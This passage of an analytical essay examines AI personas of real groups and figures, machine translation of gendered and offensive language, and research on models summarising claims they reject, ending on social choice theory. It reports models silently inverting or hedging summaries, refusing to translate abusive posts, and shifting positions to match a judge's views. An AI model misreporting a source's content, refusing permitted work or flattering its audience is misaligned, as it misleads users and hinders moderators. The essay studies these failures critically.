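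Cooper wanted the app kept out of classrooms. Black Enterprise's *New App Allows You to Chat With ‘Historical Figures’* quotes Yael Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League making the opposite complaint, that pretend conversations with Hitler "will provide fodder for bigots". Making the Himmler chatbot more accurate would have answered Cooper's objection but strengthened Eisenstat's.

Softening can also distort a portrait of a victim. In January 2025 the Berlin historian Henrik Schönemann tested an Anne Frank chatbot from the company SchoolAI. Futurism reported that he found it avoided blaming the Nazis for Frank's death. SchoolAI's *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025) gives an example in which the chatbot, asked who killed her, said she had died of illness in a concentration camp and changed the subject to "building a better future". SchoolAI found no instruction to minimise the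 Holocaust, and blamed instructions to keep answers short, stay in character and stick to the lesson's theme.

The company then told its characters to answer such questions directly and to add notes from outside the role. The revised Anne Frank character says she died in Bergen-Belsen, and a bracketed note explains that the Nazi regime organised the Holocaust. The character still adds that "despite the tragedy" she believed in people's goodness. Frank wrote her famous line about people's goodness in July 1944, about three weeks before her arrest, so nobody knows whether she still believed it in the camp.

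### A refugee and a militia commander

According to *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025), the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research built two video avatars of people caught up in Sudan's war. Aid workers could question Amina, who plays a Sudanese refugee in Chad's Metche camp, when a survey would be too slow or dangerous. Negotiators could practise on Abdalla, who plays a commander in the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group that many of the refugees fled. Both avatars use OpenAI's models and draw on a collection of reports, news, folklore and social media posts that another AI system gathered.

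Albrecht tested Amina on 20 questions from four surveys outside the collection, counting an answer as correct if it matched the most common answer among real refugees. Amina got 16 right in what Albrecht presents as a small pilot. However, twelve of the questions called for a yes or a no, and "yes" was the most common answer to ten of those. Amina got eight of the twelve right, while a chatbot that always said "yes" would have got ten right.

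The two questions where "no" was correct were both about schooling. In the surveys, 77% of women had received no education, and 54% of households said their children were not in school in 2023. Amina claimed schooling for itself and its children, which makes the refugees look better educated than they are. The scoring also rewards ignoring differences among the refugees. Amina said it had suffered physical assault on the journey, and this counted as correct because assault was the most common hazard, although only 36% of refugees reported it.

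None of the 20 questions asked what refugees think of another group. The nearest evidence is a conversation Albrecht set up between the two avatars. Most refugees in Metche are Masalit, and the RSF's fighters come mainly from Darfuri Arab groups. Human Rights Watch has called the RSF's actions crimes against humanity. Yet Abdalla called Amina's perspective "very important" and agreed that women needed safe spaces. Amina said it was "encouraging" to hear this from a man in his position, but added that he must act on his words and later reminded him of the harm he did to innocent people. Many survivors probably would not be so gracious.

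In a practice negotiation, Abdalla insisted on military escorts for aid convoys but welcomed a monitoring scheme with no military involvement. Albrecht reads these answers as the tactical pragmatism of a real armed group. A real commander might talk to the UN this way, but so would any chatbot trained to be agreeable, and only records of real negotiations could show which explanation is right. If real commanders are less reasonable than Abdalla, negotiators who practise on him will be badly prepared, and Albrecht warns that a wrong model of the other side could teach them counterproductive tactics.

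Aid workers and mediators who tried the avatars at a workshop raised objections, which Albrecht reports in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (2025). One participant asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of real ones can tell their own stories. Others feared that the avatars would "sanitize or downplay real human suffering". Albrecht replied that personas should supplement contact with refugees, never replace it, and that the communities should have the right to approve, change or reject them. In *Can AI help us hear communities more clearly and efficiently?*, MacLennan, Haupt and Koyejo describe a competition that may lead to better tests. Run by UN agencies, the World Bank and Stanford University, it aims to measure how faithfully AI reproduces real humanitarian survey answers.

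### Liv and Father Justin

In 2023, Meta launched a set of AI characters on Instagram and Facebook, including Liv, a "proud Black queer momma of two". In January 2025, the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah asked Liv how it celebrated its African American heritage. In NPR's *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'* (2025), Attiah recalls that the answer included Juneteenth, Kwanzaa, and a mother famous for fried chicken and collard greens. Liv told Attiah that its father was African American and its mother white, but told other users that it came from an Italian American family.

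Liv's portrait of Black Americans was a stereotype, which successful debiasing would have corrected. The changing family history shows a weakness specific to first-person personas. Unlike a general description of Black Americans, a character has to answer questions about its own life, such as its parents and recipes, and the model makes up whatever its developers haven't supplied.

Liv also told Attiah that its creators included no Black people. Many critics repeated this, but a model's statements about who built it are unreliable, and Attiah herself doubted the claim. Meta deleted Liv and 27 other characters the same day. Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025) quotes the company's reason, a bug that stopped users from blocking the accounts. This didn't address the complaint about representation.

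Members of a group can also build a chatbot that misrepresents their own group. In April 2024 Catholic Answers, a Californian organisation that explains and defends the Catholic faith, launched an AI priest called Father Justin to answer questions using its library of articles and talks. Staff had tested it with thousands of people over six months. The Pillar, a Catholic news site, then got it to hear a confession and recite the words of absolution, which only a real priest can give. The chatbot also said that a parent could baptise a baby with Gatorade in an emergency, which contradicts Catholic teaching.

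Hundreds of Catholics complained online, many of them as much about the character's clerical collar as about its errors. Within days the organisation's president announced that a lay character would replace the priest. In *Just “Justin” for Now*, Check (2024) explains that the priest was meant to convey knowledge and authority and to show respect for the clergy. The critics objected to giving a chatbot that authority. A wrong answer about baptism is worse from a priest than from a search engine, because Catholics have reason to trust a priest on that subject.

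### Voicing views that training discourages

These cases are anecdotes, and in most of them the results depended on the developers' instructions as well as the model. Experiments better show whether post-training itself stops models from expressing views they would reject when speaking for themselves.

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had 18 models or model settings play 800 characters from fiction, with 200 at each of four moral levels. The levels run from paragons such as Jean Valjean, through flawed but good people and egoists, to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon from *Game of Thrones*. An AI rater marked each lapse from character with a severity of 1 to 5, and the score was:

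S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

D is the sum of the severities, Dₘ is the worst single lapse, and T is the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks four times, with one lapse of severity 3 and one of severity 2, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8.

Average scores fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between flawed good people and egoists, so the difficulty starts with selfishness and malice adds little to it. The difference between paragons and villains amounts to about one extra point of severity per scene, which is consistent but modest.

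Yi and colleagues blame safety training, but their evidence is indirect because they didn't compare models before and after it. They point out that Claude Opus 4.1, from a family known for strict safety training, came only 16th at playing villains. However, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 did worse, and neither has that reputation. The results for single traits also fit this explanation poorly. Villains described as loyal drew larger penalties (3.74) than those described as cruel (3.33), though only 23 were loyal. Models may have more trouble with mixed characters than with wicked ones. That would matter for portraits of real groups, since people who dislike another group usually have ordinary virtues too.

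Some of the failures made villains cruder rather than nicer. In one scene, a cunning queen is meant to try to charm her way into a rival's tower, but Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats. A model that made the same mistake with a churchgoer who quietly distrusts atheists would produce a crude bigot, which is no more faithful than a character with no prejudice.

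Models can adopt values in character that they would normally reject. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) had GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 play eight toxic characters while answering a standard questionnaire about what matters in judging right and wrong. The characters consistently scored low on care and fairness, so post-training had not removed the models' ability to state such values. However, giving a rating is much easier than sustaining a character through a scene.

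Neither experiment involved real groups. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) used Pew's surveys to build personas whose opinion was either typical of their group or untypical, such as a liberal who wants higher military spending. Seven models wrote statements for each persona, and GPT-4 judged which side each statement supported. The table shows how often the statements supported the opinion specified in the prompt.

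| Subject | Opinion typical of the group | Opinion untypical of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The models sometimes gave the group's stereotypical opinion even when prompted to take the opposite one. A persona is therefore most likely to misrepresent members who hold a minority view within their group. Many people do, since 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

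Models trained with human feedback followed the specified opinion more often than models trained only on examples (90.3% against 81.1%). The improvement was larger for opinions associated with liberals and women than for those associated with conservatives and men. The statements also became less varied, by up to 58.2% on one measure. All these models are now old. The strongest, GPT-3.5, already had almost no gap on race or gender, but still had a 16.5-point gap on politics.

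In a third kind of experiment, models argue against their own position. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, put 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions to four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each question five times, reworded it, and kept the 145 on which every model's answer stayed the same. The models then debated each other on both sides of each question, in three turns of about 200 words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the winner.

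All four models were more persuasive when they defended the side they had favoured beforehand. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant, with more evidence. The discrepancy may be due to the debate judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever model argued for it. If it tended to favour the same sides as the debaters, they would win more often when defending those sides, even if they argued no better.

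The experiment suggests that models can make a good case for a view they reject, at least on questions like these, but not that they can speak as a typical believer.

Carro and colleagues described to the models a judge whose outlook clashed with the models' own, then let them choose a side. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely changed sides when they knew nothing about the judge. A religious persona that adapted to its audience this way would be frank about atheists with a fellow believer and polite about them with an atheist. Researchers could test this by having users who describe themselves differently ask the same persona the same questions.

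### First person, third person and stated limits

Developers can have a model play a member of a group, describe the group from outside, or play a member within limits that the user knows about. Yi and colleagues compared "first-person" prompts ("You are the character of...") with "third-person" ones ("You are playing the role of..."), and average scores differed by at most 0.06. Both prompts ask the model to play a character, so the result shows that this change of wording hardly matters, but it doesn't compare playing a member with describing the group from outside.

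*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* comes a little closer. It had five open models write self-descriptions and answer survey questions as members of various ethnic and gender groups. Some prompts began "You are a Hispanic woman", others began "Think of a Hispanic woman", and others presented the same information as an interview. Using the interview format or replacing the label with a name such as "Ms. Garcia" made the text less stereotyped and the survey answers more accurate. Developers who want a first-person persona can therefore try either change to improve it. But the "Think of" prompts asked for one imagined person's answers, not an account of Hispanic women in general.

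The rest of the comparison depends on what each design can express. Suppose 40% of a religious community distrusts atheists, and an atheist wants to prepare to visit relatives in that community.

A first-person persona can show how the distrust sounds and let the user practise replying. It can't easily convey the 40%, because a single character either distrusts atheists or doesn't. Ten characters, four of them distrustful, would restore the proportion, but few users would talk to all ten. The persona also does the least to protect people, because an atheist hears "I wouldn't want you teaching my children" as a remark addressed to them, and the chatbot attributes to the community words that no member said.

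A chatbot that describes the community in the third person, without impersonating it, can give the figure, the usual reasons for the distrust and the views of the other 60%. The atheist loses the tone of a real conversation and the chance to practise, but still learns of the distrust as a fact about some members.

Developers can limit a persona by adding information or withholding it. SchoolAI adds it in bracketed notes. A Henry Ford character designed the same way could repeat what Ford published, followed by a note that the claims were false. The note would break some of the illusion of talking to Ford without removing any content. Jewish users would still have to read the claims, but the note would make clear that they weren't the developer's own.

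Other limits leave content out. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a method for testing whether chatbots keep to their assigned roles, includes the rules for a villain in a game. The villain must stay threatening and contemptuous, but must calm down at once if the player says the safeword "lantern". It must also never voice hatred that mirrors the targeting of real identities. The safeword doesn't make the portrayal less faithful until a player uses it. The ban on real hatreds takes little away from a game villain, but in the atheist's case it would remove the attitude the user wanted to prepare for.

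If developers do withhold something, telling the user what is missing reduces the damage. A user who reads "this character will not repeat Ford's claims about Jews" knows to look for them elsewhere, but would have no reason to look if the chatbot said instead that Ford regrets everything.

### Who should build a persona

Some critics think that outsiders should not build such personas at all, however accurate they are. Attiah doubted that hiring more Black creators to make better Black chatbots was the answer, and told NPR she would "prefer humans". The workshop participants who said that refugees could speak for themselves made a similar point, as did Alcoff about authors who write as "I" on behalf of others. The objection is weaker for a Himmler chatbot, because no community has a claim to speak for him, and for a chatbot of an RSF commander, because a trainee negotiator can't easily talk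 to a real one.

The usual reply is to give the group control. Albrecht wants refugee-led organisations from Darfur to review and approve Amina, with real power over decisions. Peter and Devlin (2025) explain in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* why consultation alone may achieve little. About 1,000 Americans helped to draft principles for Anthropic's models, and the company adopted only one of those principles in its later models. Peter and Devlin also repeat a warning about "participation-washing", in which a company uses people's cheap or unpaid labour to look inclusive but gives them no influence over the result.

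However, control by the group usually means control by its leaders. Peter and Devlin themselves note that cultures develop through argument among their members. A refugee organisation could improve Amina's answers about food and schooling, but it could also remove a complaint about the organisation, or hostility towards Arabs that might put off donors. Aid workers would then be using an advocate for the refugees as a survey of their views.

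A persona built from official sources can leave out dissenters without anyone intending it. Brasch's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* describes Magisterium AI, a chatbot that draws only on 27,000 documents connected to the Church. This restriction is a sensible way to avoid Father Justin's mistake about Gatorade, but such documents are a poor source for learning why so many American Catholics reject the Church's teaching on contraception.

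Communities could have the right to correct errors but not to veto unwelcome facts. An organisation that asked for a change would have to show that the persona misstated what members believe, and the developer could publish the request. Dissenters could build or review their own persona, so that a user could put the same question to a bishop and to a parishioner who ignores his teaching. The right to approve a persona can't extend to every group. Albrecht proposes it for the communities that the avatars portray, citing Amina as the example, but the same rule would let the RSF approve Abdalla, and it would probably ask for the commander to seem even more reasonable.

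## Translating and summarising views the model rejects

A translation or summary starts from a text that someone else wrote, whereas a chatbot playing a refugee makes up most of its words. Anyone who can read the original text can therefore check what the model changed. Almost everything the model writes in either task is attributed to someone else. Human translators have long had to pass on views they find false or offensive, and their professional bodies have rules for doing so.

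### What interpreters owe the speaker

The Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators (AUSIT) makes its members responsible for conveying a message completely and accurately, but not for its content. Under AUSIT's *Code of Ethics and Code of Conduct* (2012), they may not "soften, strengthen or alter" what they convey. Interpreters speak in the first person, convey the speaker's emotions and pass on obvious untruths unchanged. They may not give an opinion on any person or subject during an assignment, even if asked. If their beliefs make it hard to stay impartial, they should decline the work or offer to withdraw.

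Courts give interpreters even less freedom. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida requires its contract interpreters to preserve the speaker's level of language without altering, omitting, adding or explaining anything. The Nevada Judiciary (2025) expects interpreters to preserve tone, style and register as well as meaning.

The Alaska Court System gives two reasons for such rules. The English record should show precisely what the person said, and someone who doesn't speak English should be on an equal footing with people who do. The second reason concerns fairness to the speaker. Suppose a witness uses an insulting word for a neighbour's ethnic group. If the interpreter replaces it with a polite one, the jury will think better of this witness than of an English speaker who said the same thing. Debiasing, by contrast, mainly protects the people a text describes, such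 as the neighbour here.

Translators can still object, as long as they do it outside the translation. AUSIT asks them to use their judgement in pointing out discriminatory language, ambiguities and factual errors to the client, unless the job calls for an exact reproduction. The American Translators Association's *Code of Ethics and Professional Practice Commentary* (2020) rules out "cleaning up" objectionable language and recommends a footnote or a note to the client for some terms with no good equivalent.

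AUSIT and the courts wrote these rules for people, who can withdraw openly so that the client can find somebody else. A model does roughly the same when it refuses to translate a text, but the rules forbid quietly softening it.

### Adapting a text to its readers

An accurate translation need not be word for word. The American Translators Association advises translators who meet a phrase like "blind as a bat" to look for an idiom in the target language with the same meaning and impact. But adapting a text to its readers can change what its author appears to believe.

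The translation theorist Lawrence Venuti made this problem central to *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995). He distinguished domestication, which adapts a foreign text to the values and expectations of the reader's culture, from foreignisation, which keeps the text's differences visible. The distinction goes back to the German theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher, who argued in 1813 that a translator can either bring the author to the reader or the reader to the author. Venuti thought British and American publishers had long preferred fluent translations, which hide the translator's work and make foreign authors sound as if they shared English-speaking readers' values.

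If a model's debiasing training penalised sexist sentences, the model might domesticate a text in this way, turning a village elder's sexist remarks about wives into ones acceptable in an American workplace. The American Translators Association warns human translators against one version of this, saying that in most cases they should not impose American gender-neutral language on a language that is "by nature patriarchal".

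Foreignisation also has risks. If a language's everyday word for "foreigner" literally means "outsider", translating it literally could make a neutral remark sound hostile. AUSIT's rule covers this too, since it forbids strengthening a message as well as softening it.

### A Turkish pronoun

The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" doesn't reveal the doctor's gender, because the pronoun *o* can mean "he" or "she". Google Translate used to translate it as "he is a doctor", but translated the matching sentence about a nurse as "she is a nurse". *Investigating Gender Bias in Turkish Language Models* (2024) traces the example to research by Caliskan and colleagues in 2017.

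Any single English pronoun adds something to this sentence. "He" and "she" add a gender. "They are a doctor" adds less, but readers may take it to mean that the person is neither a man nor a woman, or that the speaker is hiding the person's gender. Since late 2018 Google has avoided the choice by showing both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". Google Research's *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (2018) explains that the software first has to detect whether the Turkish sentence is gender-neutral, because some sentences about people are not.

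Showing every version is practical for a sentence but not for a long text. A story with five characters of unstated gender would have 2⁵ = 32 versions. A translator would have to pick one, ask the author, or write around the pronouns.

Debiasing and accuracy both require adding no gender that the source leaves out here, but AI systems have often added one. *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns* (2023) reports a ten-day test in which ChatGPT translated sentences about 50 occupations from Bengali, which also has gender-neutral pronouns. ChatGPT always used "he" for 29 occupations, including doctor and engineer, "she" for 11, and "he/she" for only six.

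Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, tested translation into English from six languages without gendered pronouns, including Turkish, Finnish and Persian. In one Finnish example, the king is a Muslim, the queen is a Christian, and *hän* (he or she) is helpful and kind. A translator who writes "he" or "she" is choosing whether this describes the Muslim king or the Christian queen. Zahraei and Emami translate it as "One is helpful and kind".

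The 2023 version of GPT-4 chose the right pronoun in 89% of the sentences where the context determined it, but in only 36% of all sentences. It therefore got only about 1% of the ambiguous sentences right. This score partly reflects an unusual standard, since few English speakers would write "one" in such a sentence. The direction of the errors is more informative. In sentences about leadership and professional success, GPT-4 and Google Translate used male pronouns four to six times as often as female ones.

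Zahraei and Emami then fine-tuned a smaller translation model, mBART-50, on examples of this kind. It scored 87.6% on their test, compared with 35.4% for GPT-4. The fine-tuning slightly reduced the quality of its ordinary translations. Its score for word overlap with human translations fell from 0.41 to 0.38, and another quality measure fell in all six languages.

Translating in the other direction can force a choice too, because many languages have separate words for a male and a female doctor. *ConGA* (2026) reports that both models it tested defaulted to masculine forms when the English text gave no gender. Models can also choose the wrong gender when the source text makes it clear. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025), the translation system OPUS-MT chose the right gender in Spanish 68% of the time when a worker's gender fitted the stereotype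 for the job, but 52% of the time when it did not. A debiased version did barely better, at 68% and 53%.

### When the source takes a side

Neutral wording distorts texts that are about gender. The Turkish sentence "Kadının yeri evidir" means that a woman's place is her home. Translating it as "A person's place is at home" would avoid offence but remove the author's claim about women. A model that has learned to prefer neutral wording therefore has to distinguish gender that the translation would add from gender that the author specified.

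Slurs create the same difficulty. A translator needs a word with about the same force in the other language, because a milder or harsher one misstates the speaker's attitude. If a witness at a hate crime trial repeats what the attacker shouted, the slur may be the best evidence of motive. An interpreter who translated the slur as "foreigner" would weaken the case of the person it was meant to hurt.

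Models trained for safety sometimes refuse to translate such texts. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) looks for toxic posts in many languages by translating them into English and running an English detector on the result. Meta's Llama 3 refused to translate some harmful posts, so the detector could not check them. A version fine-tuned for translation never refused. Here, safety training made it harder for moderators to find and remove abuse.

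Removing toxicity can also harm the groups it is meant to protect. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that current methods can suppress legitimate dialect, language mixing and expressions of identity. For example, a filter might remove a reclaimed slur that a gay writer uses affectionately among friends. Methods that work in English also often do worse in languages with less training text. A system judged only on toxicity can score well even if it erases style and cultural content. The survey recommends measuring how well a system preserves these too.

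### Summaries of claims that models reject

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models summarise a document less accurately when they disagree with it. They built 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words per document. The two documents in a pair are identical except for one claim, presented as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. The confirming version makes a claim that models accept, such as "people of all religions vary widely in behaviour and values", and the opposing version makes one that they reject, such as "Muslims are criminal and dangerous".

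The basic prompt asked for a one-sentence summary. Another model then labelled each summary. In a sample of 100, its judgement of whether a summary was faithful always matched that of most of the five human annotators. A summary was faithful if it reported the claim at full strength, whether or not a separate disclaimer followed. The labels for unfaithful responses were:

- hedging, such as changing "confirmed" to "claims"
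- inserting a judgement, such as "falsely"
- adding a correction that begins with "however"
- treating the document as fiction, satire or a thought experiment
- refusing to summarise it
- silent inversion, which means reporting the opposite of the claim with no sign of a change

The main measure is:

FaithGap = faithful summaries of confirming documents (%) − faithful summaries of opposing documents (%)

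Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised 99.0% of the confirming documents faithfully but only 66.7% of the opposing ones, so its FaithGap was 32.3 percentage points. A model that was generally bad at summarising would do badly on both, so its gap would be small.

Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from eight model families, and all had a positive gap. The smallest gap was 3.8 points, for a version of the open model Tulu 3 trained without safety data, and the largest was Claude's. Larger models in a family usually had larger gaps. Llama 3.1's gap rose from 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters to 26.1 with 70 billion. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that better models are less faithful, but the pattern is weaker across families. For example, DeepSeek-V3 is far larger than the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 but had a smaller gap, 15.8 points compared with 23.2.

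The subject of the document mattered a great deal. The table shows how often six of the models summarised opposing documents faithfully.

| Model | Factual and mathematical errors | Health and science misinformation | Hostile claims about groups | Contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 88% | 25% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 64% | 59% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85% | 77% | 68% | 97% |
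| Llama 3.1 70B | 65% | 61% | 54% | 91% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 77% | 44% | 31% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 65% | 87% | 97% |

Five of these six models were least faithful on hostile claims about groups. Claude's results are the most striking. It faithfully summarised most false claims about vaccines and cold fusion, but only a quarter of the hostile claims about groups. A general tendency to summarise false claims less faithfully would not produce that difference, but training against bias could.

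However, the hostile claims are also presented as factual findings from a study that never took place. A model might refuse to repeat "Muslims are criminal and dangerous" because the claim is hostile or false, or because the document looks like propaganda. A cleaner test would use a sermon in which a preacher admits to distrusting atheists. "The preacher distrusts atheists" is an accurate summary of that sermon, so a model that softened it could not be correcting an error.

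The last column pools political, historical and moral, and open scientific questions. Examples include the claims that immigration lowers native workers' wages and that schools should teach only abstinence. Each of the 22 checkpoints faithfully summarised at least 86.6% of the opposing documents in this group, and the average FaithGap was about zero. The results do not separate political documents from the rest, but GPT-4o failed on only eight of the 306 documents, so it must have summarised at least 92% of the 102 political ones faithfully. Models may therefore be much better at reporting ordinary political disagreement than at reporting hostility to a group.

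### Refusal, hedging and silent inversion

Two models with similar gaps can fail in very different ways. On the opposing documents about misinformation and hostility, Claude refused 46.6% of the time and silently inverted the claim 1.3% of the time, while a version of Tulu 3 70B inverted it 46.9% of the time. Unlike a refusal, an inverted summary gives the user no reason to read the document.

In one example, a document asserted that same-sex parents raise psychologically damaged children. GPT-4o's summary instead described a comprehensive international study that had found no evidence of harm. A researcher using the model to monitor anti-gay publications would have missed this document and read about an invented study that supported the opposite view.

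Asking a model to reason step by step before summarising often worsened the results. Llama 3.1 70B's gap rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Claude faithfully summarised only 10.3% of opposing documents, and its rate for confirming ones fell to 42.4%, because it often argued that the document was fabricated and treated it as such. On contested questions, Claude's rate fell from 98% to 31%, so the reassuring result for political content depends on the prompt, at least for Claude. Reasoning didn't worsen every model's results, and the gap for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 shrank slightly.

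The problem also appeared when models answered a question about the document, judged whether the document supported a claim, or extracted its main conclusion almost word for word. Claude's gap in the extraction task was 45.4 points, the largest in the study. Zahraei and colleagues did not test translation, dialogue or tasks with several documents, but a model that inverts a claim when summarising it in English might well soften it when translating it from Turkish.

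The results were milder for real documents. Seven models summarised 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation, and between 37% and 46% of their summaries were unfaithful under the basic prompt. Silent inversion almost disappeared, and most of the unfaithful summaries were hedged. But under the labelling instructions, phrases such as "according to the document" count as hedging. For a Reddit post, "the author claims that" is often the most accurate description, and it clearly attributes the claim. If hedged summaries counted as faithful, the unfaithful share would fall to between 5% and 19%.

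Newer models have replaced many of the ones tested. Zahraei and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the other task formats, but excluded them because their output was empty or unusable.

### Where in training the gap appears

Zahraei and colleagues could compare checkpoints from successive stages of post-training for four models. The stages were, in order, supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely), and reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that software can check. The table gives the FaithGap after each stage, in percentage points.

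| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled during preference training in all four models. In Tulu 3 70B, preference training also made the failures harder to notice. Silent inversion rose from 6.2% to 46.9% on misinformation and hostile claims, while hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

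To find out how much of this comes from safety training, Zahraei and colleagues trained their own 8-billion-parameter models on the Tulu 3 data, with and without the safety examples. After preference training, removing those examples reduced the gap on misinformation and hostile claims from 40.4 to 32.9 points. They call safety training a primary driver of unfaithfulness on this material. The experiment shows that it contributes, but more than four-fifths of the gap remained without the safety examples. Removing them also sharply lowered the model's score on safety tests, from 80.1 to 48.4.

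They attribute the rest to preference data that penalises faithful summaries of objectionable documents. They checked this on Tulu 3's reward model, a separate model that learns to score answers as reviewers would. It scored the faithful answer higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions, but in only 78.6% on misinformation and hostile claims. The rate was lowest for health misinformation, at 50%. For hostile claims about groups, it was 71.6% in one set and 93.9% in a larger one. The reward model usually favoured faithful answers about such claims, which fits poorly with the idea that reviewers' preferences taught the language model to suppress them.

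### Partial repairs

The simplest fix, telling the model to report only what the document states, worked well for some models. The share of opposing documents that GPT-4o summarised faithfully rose from 78.6% to 96.1%, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 83.2% to 97.0%. Claude improved only from 66.7% to 75.5%, and on hostile claims it still failed 60% of the time. Four of the 15 models tested got worse. Even GPT-4o sometimes failed to follow the instruction. Given a document asserting that people with mental illness are inherently dangerous, it wrote that researchers had found "no empirical evidence" for the idea.

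Changing the training data had a larger effect on Tulu 3 8B. Zahraei and colleagues reran its preference training with 1,119 pairs in which the preferred answer was a faithful summary of an opposing document. The overall gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points, and the share of faithful summaries of opposing documents about misinformation and hostility rose from 55% to 85%. They did not test whether the retrained model had become less safe in other ways.

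They also identified a pattern in the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B that differed between the confirming and opposing versions of a document. Removing this pattern while the model was running corrected 11 of 12 unfaithful summaries in a hand-picked set of 30, and made one faithful summary unfaithful. Shifting the model's activity along a related pattern raised the share of faithful summaries in a set of 100 from 76% to 93%. The pattern seems to separate the language of reporting, such as "according to", from the language of disagreement, such as "despite". So the model may represent the difference between reporting a claim and disputing it, and training could build on that.

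### The separate disclaimer

Zahraei and colleagues count a summary with a disclaimer as faithful if the disclaimer is clearly separate from the summary. One of their examples reports that, according to the document, a major study has conclusively proved that the MMR vaccine causes autism. A note in brackets adds that this contradicts established scientific evidence. If the summary instead used the phrase "a study falsely claimed", the reader couldn't tell whether "falsely" came from the document or from the model.

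The disclaimer, like a translator's note to a client, lets the model object in its own voice without weakening the author's claim. The model can then avoid endorsing a claim without hiding it, so it has much less reason to alter the summary.

An instruction to summarise faithfully can accidentally forbid disclaimers. Under the basic prompt, Gemma 3 12B faithfully summarised 86.9% of the documents that made hostile claims about groups, often with a disclaimer. A stricter prompt told it not to add its own "knowledge, opinion, or judgment" about whether the claim was true. The disclaimers disappeared, but the share of faithful summaries fell to 60.6% because the model, with no permitted way to object, changed the content of the summaries more often. The larger Gemma 3 27B, however, rose from 82.6% to 93.6% under the stricter prompt. Zahraei and colleagues tried only one such instruction. Another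 could ask for a faithful summary first and allow a labelled note afterwards.

A disclaimer suits some texts better than others. Court interpreters may not explain anything, so in court the note would have to go somewhere other than the translation. Disclaimers are also easier to write for false factual claims than for contested moral views. A model can note that a false claim about vaccines and autism "contradicts established scientific evidence", but no study can refute the belief that a wife should obey her husband. If the model called that belief wrong, it would be giving its own opinion on a contested question. It could instead note that many people reject the belief, which would add information without taking a side.

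## What social choice theory shows about competing groups

Many groups use the same AI model, and they often want different answers from it. Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's rankings, votes or judgements into one collective result. List (2013), in *Social choice theory*, describes it as a cluster of models and results rather than a single theory. Some of the best-known results are proofs that no method can have every attractive property, and researchers have begun to apply these proofs to language models.

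### Treating voters and options alike

The simplest case is a choice between two options. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only method that meets four conditions:

- Decisiveness: every combination of votes gives a definite result, which may be a tie.
- Anonymity: voters count alike, so only the number of votes on each side matters.
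- Neutrality: options count alike, so if everybody switched sides, the result would switch too.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards it, it wins.

For each condition, Hansen's 2009 slides on the proof give a rule that breaks it. For example, counting one person's vote twice breaks anonymity, and requiring a two-thirds majority for one option breaks neutrality. Neutrality here concerns only the voting method, unlike the political kinds.

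Neither anonymity nor neutrality protects a minority from being misdescribed. Suppose 60 members of group A and 40 members of group B vote on whether a chatbot should give an accurate description of B or a caricature. If everyone in A votes for the caricature and everyone in B votes against it, the caricature wins 60–40, and the vote meets all four conditions. Neutrality even rules out a method that favours the accurate description because it is accurate, since a neutral method must treat the options alike.

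### Arrow's theorem

Things get harder with three or more options. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow looked for a method that turns individual rankings into a collective ranking and meets these conditions:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking covers all the options and has no cycles, so if X ranks above Y and Y above Z, then X ranks above Z.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, X ranks above Y.
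- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank X against Y. This condition is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail.

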